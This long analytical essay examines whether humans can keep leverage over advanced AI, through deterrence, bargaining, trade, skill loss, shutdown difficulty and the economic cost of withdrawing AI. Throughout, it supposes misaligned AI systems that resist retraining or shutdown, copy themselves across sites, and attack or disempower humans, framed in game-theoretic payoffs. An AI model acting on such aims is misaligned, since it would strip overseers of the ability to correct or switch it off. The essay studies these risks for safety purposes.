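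Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping or ending human control but would run real risks in an all-out conflict. They accept that a high-power system might neither need humans nor fear them. Power is different from self-sufficiency, because an AI population might be able to maintain itself but still lose a war, or might win the war and then stop running when the electrical grid failed. Deterrence is most likely to work while AI systems can neither win safely nor maintain themselves without humans afterwards.

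Even then, the AI systems' need for labour protects only the people they need, and they could coerce those people instead of killing them.

### Why promises fail when power shifts

If humans couldn't deter self-sufficient AI, they might still hope to reach an agreement with it before their leverage lapses. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should usually find a division that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein applies a 1995 model of this kind, by the political scientist James Fearon, to humans and AI.

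Let p be one side's chance of winning and d the share of the disputed resources that a war would destroy. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Both would do better with any division that gave each side more than 0.4, such as an even split.

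Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each expects a war to leave it with 0.56 of what is at stake, and no split can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. They have fought no wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff, and people who saw AI as a docile tool might not think there was anyone to bargain with.

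Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, even when both sides agree about the odds. In such cases, a party cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell, another political scientist, analyzed this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that everything humans and AI systems will ever have to divide is worth 1, of which 0.1 is available today and 0.9 will be available later. Humans could secure 0.80 of the total by a confrontation today. If they wait, the AI systems will become so strong that humans can hold on to at most 0.30 of the later value, whatever anybody has promised. Even if the AI systems offer them everything available today, humans will get only

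0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

Both sides might prefer a peaceful deal that gave humans slightly more than 0.80, since a confrontation would probably destroy something. But to reach 0.80, humans would have to receive about 78 per cent of the later value, and by then nobody could make the AI systems hand it over. Even if the AI systems were sincere when they promised it, humans could not know that they would keep the promise.

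If humans kept a deterrent that secured 0.80 of the later value, waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.82, slightly more than a confrontation, and the bargain would hold. The United States was in a similar position in the 1940s. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States could let the opportunity pass partly because it would still have its own weapons and would not have to rely on Soviet promises.

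This explains why promises fail, but it does not show that a confrontation would be wise. The 0.80 is an assumption. If a confrontation would secure humans only 0.35, because it might fail or would wreck much of what they live on, they would do better to wait and get 0.37, even if they trusted nobody.

The speed of the change also matters. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon on gradual shifts in power, which rational parties may be able to manage by renegotiating. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and Goldstein expects AI to produce them. Some of the things that humans and AI systems might bargain over would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system in every later negotiation, and allowing the system to improve itself would do the same to humans. Even a compromise on either point would give one side an advantage that it could use to demand more.

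Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. This would address the cause of the problem, but someone would have to enforce the limits. Humans could do that much more easily before their leverage over AI lapses than afterward.

### Keeping a war limited

Opponents who fail to prevent a war can sometimes agree to limit it, even without talking to each other. They do this through what Schelling called focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Each side observes the limit because it expects the other to do the same. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would share few focal points. For example, if AI systems had no cities, the two sides could not agree to spare each other's cities.

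He suggests creating some similarities on purpose. Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides had a border to fight over or respect. They could also publish a list matching each human city with a cluster of AI computers, so that the AI systems would know what they would lose if they attacked that city. These ideas would give humans something to threaten only if the AI systems kept enough of what they valued in the places on the list, and systems that could copy themselves would have good reason to keep it elsewhere.

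A commenter on the web forum LessWrong doubts that bargaining, as discussed in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is the right way to think about conflict with AI. The commenter compares an AI disaster to an asteroid or a hurricane, and thinks that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem. Goldstein largely accepts this for AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, and limits his model to systems of roughly human power. His remedies are therefore most useful while humans could still do AI systems serious harm.

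### Salib and Goldstein's case for trade

Salib and Goldstein believe that trade could keep the peace between humans and AI, because both sides would gain more from it than from fighting. They start from current law, under which companies own their AI systems and may switch them off or retrain them at will. A company has strong reason to do this to a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not want, and a misaligned system that can plan ahead has equally strong reason to resist.

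They represent the result with payoffs for each side. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and "ignore" means leaving it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

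Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or retrained, and conclude that it would be too fragile. It could make obedience worthwhile for the AI, but only under some assumptions about the payoffs. If the reward for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right produces peace. The right would also burden humans, so an AI would expect them to take it back when it became inconvenient. A contract not to fight would be no better, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left for the loser to go to.

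They propose to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, for example. Courts can enforce a small bargain like this one, and each side comes out ahead. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. The payoffs then look like this:

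| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is an improvement, because a side that expects trade now has no reason to attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, so conflict remains possible. The two sides would need enough trust to start trading and to continue whenever one fears an attack.

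The result also depends on how patient each side is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. With heavy discounting, however, no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of trades that each yield 3 is worth more than 5,000 today only if each side discounts by less than 0.06 per cent per trade. With one trade a week, that is about 3 per cent a year. A side that expected the other to turn on it soon would discount the future much more steeply than that.

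Salib and Goldstein draw their evidence that trade encourages peace from relations between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in both cases the two sides needed roughly the same things to live, and neither was becoming vastly more capable than the other.

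Trade itself could bring about such a change. AI systems that owned property could spend their earnings on chips, robots and power plants, and so become self-sufficient sooner. Their payoff from attacking would then rise, whereas the table assumes it stays the same. Humans might still prefer this to a conflict today, even though the trade that kept the peace would also fund the loss of their leverage.

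### Whether trade would keep humans alive

Peace through trade can last only as long as humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to sell for a very long time because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than somebody else would. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do it in an hour, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, AI systems might hire humans to maintain servers, even if robots could do the job better, because they had more valuable uses for the computing power needed to control the robots.

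The most serious objection is that gains from trade may not cover what humans need to live. Suppose a technician needs 10 units of energy a day for food and heating, and a robot could do the same day's work with 4. An AI short of energy would give the technician no more than 4 units for the work. Both would gain from the deal, since the technician would otherwise get nothing, but the technician would still starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger, writing that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave humans without any.

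The outcome is better if the AI is short of computer chips. Suppose controlling the robot takes computing time that the AI could use for something worth another 50 units of energy. The AI would then pay the technician up to 54, far more than the technician needs. Humans don't need chips to live, so the AI could pay them in things it had plenty of.

This depends on the AI systems remaining short of something that humans don't use. Over a few years, that might well be chips. Over a longer period, AI systems that wanted more chips could build more factories and power plants, which would need land, water and energy that humans also need. Human work might then be worth less to the AI systems than the cost of keeping humans alive, even though humans would still have a comparative advantage.

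Humans might live on rent instead of wages, because they would own land, mines and power plants that AI systems wanted to use. This could keep them comfortable even if nobody wanted their labour. But the AI systems would have to keep paying rent for property they were strong enough to take. Courts could help only if they could enforce judgments against the AI systems, so the commitment problem would remain.

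The proposal is therefore strongest during the dependence window, when AI systems need human work and humans can still defend the courts. It might get both sides into the habit of keeping small promises. Whether that habit would survive a full lapse of human leverage depends on what AI systems came to value, which the payoffs in the model do not determine.

### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues use "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" to describe a standoff between governments rather than between humans and AI. If one state tried to gain control over the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project, partly because they feared how that state would use the system and partly because the state might lose control of it.

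The rivals could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or damage its chips. If that failed, they could openly attack its computers, bomb its data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already close to this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They recommend that states make the likely steps of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service by mistake.

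The threat here has to deter political leaders and company executives, who have cities, careers and lives to lose and can call a project off. The AI system they are fighting over makes no decisions in the standoff. The threat also works because people still have to build and repair the data centres. Once an AI population could do that work itself and had spread to many sites, damaging one project would no longer stop it.

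The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect even between states. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme threatens to attack a rival before it finishes building something. It is more like Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor than the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence how close its rival was, and either overestimating or underestimating could do great harm. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to argue that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

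If the standoff held, it could postpone a lapse by discouraging governments from handing AI research over to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a way to give states time and a reason to agree on inspections and shared off-switches while sabotage can still stop a project, but they do not expect it to last for decades.

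## What could make the loss of leverage permanent

If neither deterrence nor trade protected humans after their leverage over AI lapsed, they might die out, lose influence over their future for a time, or lose it for good. Extinction is irreversible, but it is harder to tell whether a loss of influence is permanent, because a population that will regain its influence in a century may look much like one that never will.

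Disempowerment by AI would be irreversible only if nobody were left who was able and willing to take power back, or if whoever held power never weakened. Neither condition held in Poland, which regained its independence in 1918, 123 years after Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of it. Millions of Poles still wanted a country of their own, and the empires that ruled them had collapsed. Even so, anyone writing in 1900 could reasonably have called the loss permanent.

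In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki warn against treating a delayed recovery as a permanent loss. A forecaster who estimates the chance that people will not have recovered by 2100 should report exactly that. To call the loss irreversible, the forecaster also has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable after 2100.

### Adding up the risk

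Sienicki and Sienicki divide the risk of a permanent loss into two parts. Let p be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. Let Q be the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, including a collapse from which the survivors can never rebuild. Finally, let G be the probability of a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe. The total risk is

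p × (1 − Q) + G.

Suppose p is 10 per cent, Q is 80 per cent and G is 3 per cent. The total is then 2 + 3 = 5 per cent, whereas counting only catastrophes treats G as zero and gives 2 per cent. If food stores and emergency plans raised Q to 90 per cent, the first part would halve and the total would fall to 4 per cent. These preparations might not reduce G, because a gradual loss of influence can happen without an emergency to trigger them.

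Q can also mislead on its own. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that people recover in 8 of those 10. A safety measure then prevents 6 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the unrecoverable ones, leaving 2 recoverable and 1 unrecoverable. Q has dropped from 80 to 67 per cent, although the measure has halved the number of unrecoverable catastrophes.

Four mechanisms might explain why a loss of leverage would be permanent, which the formula does not explain. Human work could lose its value, people could forget how to do it, AI systems could become too hard to switch off, and those in power could preserve their goals indefinitely.

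### When nobody needs human work

Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this need without any AI system trying to seize power. Companies would replace workers with machines that did the job better or more cheaply, and officials would turn to AI for advice for the same reason. Machines could eventually compete with people in almost every role, including as artists and companions.

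A loss of influence in one part of society would make losses elsewhere more likely. People without wages pay little tax, so their government comes to depend on whoever owns the machines. It has less reason to provide schools or hospitals, and a general strike no longer threatens it. People may still vote, but they have few ways to respond if the government ignores the result. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

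*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI systems. Those teams might win because they work faster, even if their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. Important work could then drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it.

The same process could change culture. Until now, societies whose beliefs made their members unproductive or killed them have tended to lose ground to others. If machines do the work, a society could prosper economically with beliefs that are disastrous for the humans in it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds this part convincing, though he disagrees with much of the argument.

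Davidson's main objection is that some people who lose their wages would still have income from shares, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, everything the economy produces goes to human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the AI systems. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. As long as humans had most of the money, they would remain the main customers for culture, whoever produced it.

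He accepts that this could leave a few owners, executives and officials with nearly all the power. But he can't see how those few would lose it too if they had honest AI advisers warning them of the danger and only a small number of people to coordinate with. He guesses that a future in which AI does what its makers intend and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

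Even if this objection holds, rule by a few humans who need nobody's labour could be as hard to escape as rule by AI for the billions of people outside the small group. Davidson's remedies, ownership and taxation, require a state that will enforce them against the strongest party, and a promise to do so is subject to the commitment problem.

Davidson also gives the strongest version he can of the argument he rejects. In a world with perhaps twenty leading AI companies, people might come to think it harmless for AI systems to sometimes pursue their own aims. They might buy AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. Those who objected would use AI less and found fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth would shrink without anyone having to seize it. Davidson calls this plausible but is not convinced it would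 happen, partly because it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years. With millions of AI researchers working on the problem, he expects that AI would either become much better aligned or turn out so badly misaligned that the danger was no longer gradual.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but omit the feedback that would slow or reverse it. People notice what is happening, form movements and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that if governments do not redistribute the gains or protect some human roles, people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out to it could form opposing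 political blocs. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

His examples show that resistance is likely, but also that it works better when employers still need the people resisting. The machine-breakers soon lost, while the writers won some limits on AI because the studios still needed their scripts. Workers whom nobody needed could still march or riot, but they couldn't win by striking.

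Populations without economic power have sometimes overthrown their rulers, often because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume a security force strengthened by AI would prevent a revolution. Such a force could make a long period of powerlessness permanent. If machines did the policing and fighting in addition to other work, no group of people could bring a government down by refusing to obey. Until then, voters could still tax the owners of AI, spread ownership more widely and keep people in the army and police.

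### When people forget how to do the work

Humans who could take back the work might find that they no longer knew how to do it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to argue that this kind of loss could be sudden and practically irreversible. The model follows two quantities that each run from 0 to 1. H is how skilled people are at a kind of task, and D is the share of those tasks they hand over to AI. Skill changes at the rate

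α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part is learning. People learn by doing the tasks they have not handed over, 1 − D, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The number ε, set at 0.01, lets people start again from nothing through teaching or training. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people hand over more. The constants α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting.

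The share of tasks that people hand over changes at the rate

γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D),

where K is how good the AI is. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also because others are doing so. The constants γ and δ measure the strength of these two motives. A circle can then set in: delegation erodes skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, which leads to more delegation.

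Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate from four studies:

| Skill | Observed decline | Period | Estimated forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance after practice with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopies | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Spatial memory among users of satellite navigation | about 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
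| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single measurement, so the model was bound to fit it. Some of the measurements are also a poor match for what the model describes. The students scored 17 per cent lower than classmates who had practised without AI, which might mean they learned less, not that they forgot anything. The figure for pilots is the proportion who failed a test, but Park and colleagues treat it as a 38 per cent drop in average skill.

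Their broader test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 and treats internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation with three parameters. Simpler curves fit slightly better but need 16 or 30 parameters. The comparison makes the model look simpler than it is, because the count of three leaves out the starting score its equations need for each country. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show that technology caused the falling scores.

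In simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, people keep most of their skill, with H above 0.80, when the AI is less than 80 per cent as good as a human expert. H settles at 0.59 when the AI is 85 per cent as good, and drops to 0.16 at 90 per cent. Park and colleagues therefore put a critical threshold near 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the assumptions. By their measure, which compares test scores, GPT-4 reached it in 2023. They warn that test scores probably overstate how well AI does real work. They also warn that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model, and nobody has observed such a collapse.

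They also claim that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equations do not support this as a general rule. If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and skill grows faster as it returns. Recovering from no skill to half of full skill then takes about 4.6 ÷ α. In their simulations, a 25-fold cut in ε, from 0.25 to 0.01, lengthens recovery only from 28 time units to 78.

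The rates fitted to the school scores are 0.013 for learning and 0.004 for forgetting. Read as yearly rates, they imply that a decade of total delegation would destroy only about 4 per cent of the skill, although relearning half of a completely lost skill would take about 350 years. For a decade of delegation to take centuries to undo, people would have to forget quickly and learn very slowly, and none of the data sets shows both.

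The model also assumes that nobody notices what is going on or delegates less for fear of losing a skill. Jedlička finds the same gap in accounts of gradual disempowerment. Airlines and regulators do worry about losing skills, and the American aviation authority already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often. In the study of students, a version of the AI that gave hints without answers eliminated the decline. Regular practice helps in the simulations too, though less than Park and colleagues' summary suggests. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises H by 92 per cent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Raising it to 0.53 takes two days of practice in every five.

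Forgetting alone probably couldn't make disempowerment irreversible, because people first developed all these skills without teachers. Lee guesses that restarting the semiconductor industry without its workers might take decades, but the industry would still recover. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to stop people from learning again, such as AI systems that controlled the factories and kept humans out. Loss of skill matters more because it delays recovery, and a society that needs thirty years to retrain its engineers may not have that long.

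### When a system becomes hard to switch off

Officials at the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that would make this difficult. Enough of any one property could be sufficient.

| Property | Why it makes switching off harder | Example outside AI | Possible remedy |
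|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash flood | Caution in building it; quicker shutdown mechanisms might help a little |
| Imperceptibility | People do not see its power or its harmful aims in time | Coup by trusted officers | Tools that reveal how AI systems work inside |
| Robustness | Losing one part does not stop the rest | The internet | None that Sourbut can identify |
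| Dependence | People would lose something they value | Large bank | Less reliance on unproven systems; plans for doing without them |
| Defence | The system can resist or retaliate | Army | Better computer security; fewer weapons to capture |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows | Invasive weed | Monitoring of computing power, though probably too late once copies are spreading |

Engineers build some of these properties in on purpose, for example by making sure that a service keeps running if somebody pulls out a power cable. Competition for customers encourages companies to make AI systems fast and useful, which makes them harder to give up. Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble first, as much because people become attached to AI companions as because businesses rely on AI.

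An AI system quickly becomes harder to shut down as it runs at more sites, because a single surviving copy might spread again. Suppose people have a 99 per cent chance of shutting down each site, and the chances are independent. They then have a 90 per cent chance of shutting down all the sites if there are 10, a 37 per cent chance if there are 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance if there are 1,000.

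Even so, people have eradicated things that spread without permission and couldn't be switched off. Smallpox had infected people on every inhabited continent, but vaccination campaigns eradicated it in the 1970s, about 180 years after Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine. The virus could mutate, but it couldn't anticipate the vaccinators' plans or persuade governments to stop them. An AI system with Sourbut's fourth and fifth properties, dependence and defence, might both anticipate plans to remove it and persuade governments to abandon them.

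Humans could also regain leverage because hardware wears out. An AI population that cannot replace its chips and power equipment will shrink, even if nobody can find all its copies. Humans could wait for this to happen, provided that everyone stopped supplying new parts. As long as AI systems need people to make their hardware, being hard to switch off is therefore temporary. It could become permanent after a full lapse, when the systems could build replacements faster than humans could find and destroy them.

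### When goals outlast the people who chose them

The empires that ruled Poland grew weak, as all human governments have so far. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and officials gradually stop believing in the system they serve. A government run by AI might avoid all of this, because it could copy its officials exactly and check the copies for errors.

Computers routinely correct errors in stored data. A simple method is to keep three copies of the data, compare them at regular intervals and repair any copy that disagrees with the other two. Suppose each copy of a given bit, the smallest unit of data, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing between checks. The system makes a mistake only if at least two copies change, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of a mistake is about 1 in 100 million. More copies and more frequent checks can make accidental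 changes as rare as needed.

The meaning of a law can change even if its words stay the same, though. Americans have preserved the text of their constitution for more than two centuries while disagreeing about what it requires. A government could use AI to make the meaning more stable by storing a system that understood its founding rules and restarting the original whenever a dispute arose, as if the Supreme Court could still consult the men who wrote the constitution.

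The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people now alive may well see several developments that would make the effects of present choices last. These include institutions enforced by highly capable AI, a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space, and the first people or other beings who never die of old age. He isn't very confident that these will happen. He makes the argument in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), in reply to the common view that the effects of present choices eventually fade, with extinction as the exception.

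In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes that any such arrangement would last forever. He writes that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to "forever", but competition that distant would be little help to people living under the arrangement in the meantime.

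A more practical objection is that copying protects a government only from its own errors. Rivals could still defeat it, and its AI systems might handle new circumstances badly if it stopped them from changing their minds. To last indefinitely, it would need to face no serious rivals at home or abroad, and to keep adapting its methods without ever revising its aims. No government has come close to this, although none has had officials it could copy.

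If the people who set up an AI-run institution built in a way out, such as an expiry date or a rule letting humans amend its aims, error correction would preserve that provision as faithfully as everything else. They would have to include it while they still had the leverage to insist.

### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the view of AI behind most of these worries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. After a technology is invented, companies still have to find uses for it and reorganise their work around it, as factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors made much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They expect people to stay in charge, and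 more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

If they are right, people will have time to respond. Workers could organise, schools could notice which skills were disappearing, and regulators could learn from small failures before large ones occurred. Davidson similarly would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand the problem better and have stronger AI to help them.

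It is unclear how much time this leaves. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that "gradual" may mean only a few years, because people use the word in contrast to a sudden takeover. Cotra doubts that delay would hold for the AI industry itself, which could automate its own mines, factories and power plants well before the average hospital or law firm had adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy even if humanity lost its leverage early.

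A slow change can still be irreversible. Electricity took decades to spread, and people had plenty of chances to object, but no modern society could now give it up. This dependence has not disempowered anyone, because the grid has no aims and needs people to run it. Self-sufficient AI would not need people, and it might have aims. If it did, a slow transition would help only if people used the time to keep a way to take back control.

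The strongest reason to think a lapse might be reversible is that AI systems would inherit a fragile industry. If that industry still relied on a handful of plants, then an earthquake, a war or a software fault could destroy something the AI systems did not know how to rebuild. They would need human workers again, and humans would recover their leverage without fighting for it. But this would work only if enough people still had the necessary skills. The best chance would come in the first few years after the lapse, when the AI systems had few spare plants and many of the people who used to run the plants were still alive.

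## What withdrawing support from AI would cost humans

Humans could use their leverage over AI systems before it lapsed by withholding power, chips or repairs, but they would lose whatever those systems had been doing for them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that shutting AI down becomes more disruptive as economies come to rely on it. Competition pushes companies and governments to automate, and each new use adds to what a shutdown would interrupt.

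Human leverage could therefore weaken even while AI systems still needed people, because using it would harm humans more and more. Sourbut lists people's dependence on AI among the reasons a dangerous system may be hard to unplug, but its importance depends on how much harm unplugging would do.

### What people would lose

Most obviously, people would lose the services AI provides. Programmers would have to write more of their own code, and companies would need more people to answer customers and check documents. These losses would continue until the systems came back or people found other ways to do the work.

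Data centres and chips would also stand idle. Their owners could not recover the money already spent and would lose what the equipment could have earned. Chips go out of date quickly, so a delay wastes part of their useful life. If $10 billion worth of chips would normally last five years, leaving them idle for six months would waste about $1 billion. Construction workers and technicians would lose their jobs, although electricians are scarce enough that many of them would soon find other work.

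Shareholders and lenders would lose money too. A data-centre company's share price already reflects the services that investors expect it to sell, so adding all of these losses to the value of the missing services would count some of the harm twice. Financial losses do extra harm when they spread, for example if lenders who have lost money on data centres stop lending to unrelated businesses.

Some of the financial losses might happen without any withdrawal. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) argues that the American economy has reached the peak of an AI bubble. He warns of a crisis in private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) because these funds have lent too much to software firms and AI data centres. If he is right, withdrawing support might bring forward losses that investors would have suffered anyway.

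The most serious harm would come where AI runs safety-critical work. A failure of ordinary software gives some idea of that harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

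The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why failures like this spread. In a complex system with little slack, one fault can set off others before anybody understands what is happening. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Perrow's idea to accidents caused by AI. He expects these accidents to become a normal part of life as companies add AI to systems that are already complicated. Suddenly withdrawing AI from those systems could cause failures that spread in the same way.

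Money is a poor measure of this kind of harm. Software that helps dispatch ambulances accounts for a tiny part of a country's output. But if a city handled 10,000 emergency calls a day, and slower dispatch raised the share of callers who died from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent, ten more people would die each day.

Governments could reduce the danger by exempting hospitals, power grids and emergency services from a shutdown, or by giving them time to prepare. They could also maintain the people, skills and equipment needed to run essential services without AI. But if the purpose of the shutdown is to stop a dangerous system, exemptions might let it keep running at the exempt sites.

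### Estimating the loss of output

Economists can estimate the loss from a small cut in the supply of AI with Hulten's theorem. The proportional fall in output is roughly the input's share of output multiplied by the proportional cut in its supply. If AI accounts for 2 per cent of output and its supply falls by 10 per cent, output falls by about 0.2 per cent. The reasoning is that firms keep buying an input until another dollar's worth adds only about a dollar to what they produce, so its price reflects what they would lose by having slightly less.

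The rule can badly underestimate the loss from a large cut. A firm that loses a tenth of its AI can give up the least valuable uses, but if it loses nine-tenths, it has to give up some of the most valuable ones too. The loss then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. This elasticity is high if people or simpler software can readily take over from AI, and low if the rest of the work can't go on without it.

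A constant-elasticity model shows how much this matters. Let s be AI's share of output before the cut, A the fraction of AI that remains, and σ the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output as a fraction of its earlier level is

Y = [(1 − s) + s × A^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes Y = A^s.

One case has a 2 per cent share, a 90 per cent cut and an elasticity of 0.5. The exponent on A is −1, so the remaining 0.1 becomes 10. The bracket is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, and output is 1 ÷ 1.18, or about 85 per cent of its original level. The table gives the fall in output for this and several other cases.

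| AI share and size of cut | Share × cut | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% share, 10% cut | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2% share, 90% cut | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 15% |
| 10% share, 90% cut | 9% | 13% | 21% | 47% |

These results are not forecasts, because the shares and elasticities are invented and the model leaves out financial panic, deaths and the time people need to change jobs. It also leaves out any benefit from switching AI off. Jackson argues that the value of AI is what remains after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and a withdrawal would avoid some of those losses.

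In these figures, the elasticity hardly matters for a small cut but matters a great deal for a large one. A 47 per cent fall would be much worse than the Great Depression, when American output fell by more than a quarter.

They are also rates of loss, so the total depends on how long the withdrawal lasts. A 15 per cent fall that lasted four days would reduce a year's output by less than 0.2 per cent. People would get better at working without AI over time, which would raise the elasticity. The first week of a long withdrawal might therefore be worse than the tenth, unless something essential ran out in between.

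### Why the cost could rise

In this model, a withdrawal causes a larger loss if AI's share of output grows or if AI becomes harder to replace. If the share rises from 2 to 10 per cent while the elasticity stays at 2, the loss from a 90 per cent cut rises from 2.7 to 13 per cent. If the share stays at 2 per cent but the elasticity falls from 2 to 0.5, the loss rises to 15 per cent. A country could therefore become much more dependent on AI without spending a larger share of its income on it.

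A small share can even be a sign that an essential input has become cheap. Most people in rich countries spend little on water, but they couldn't do without it. In the model with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in the supply of AI lowers its share of output from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Taking away 90 per cent of that AI would then reduce output by 9 per cent, although multiplying the share by the cut gives a loss of only 1 per cent.

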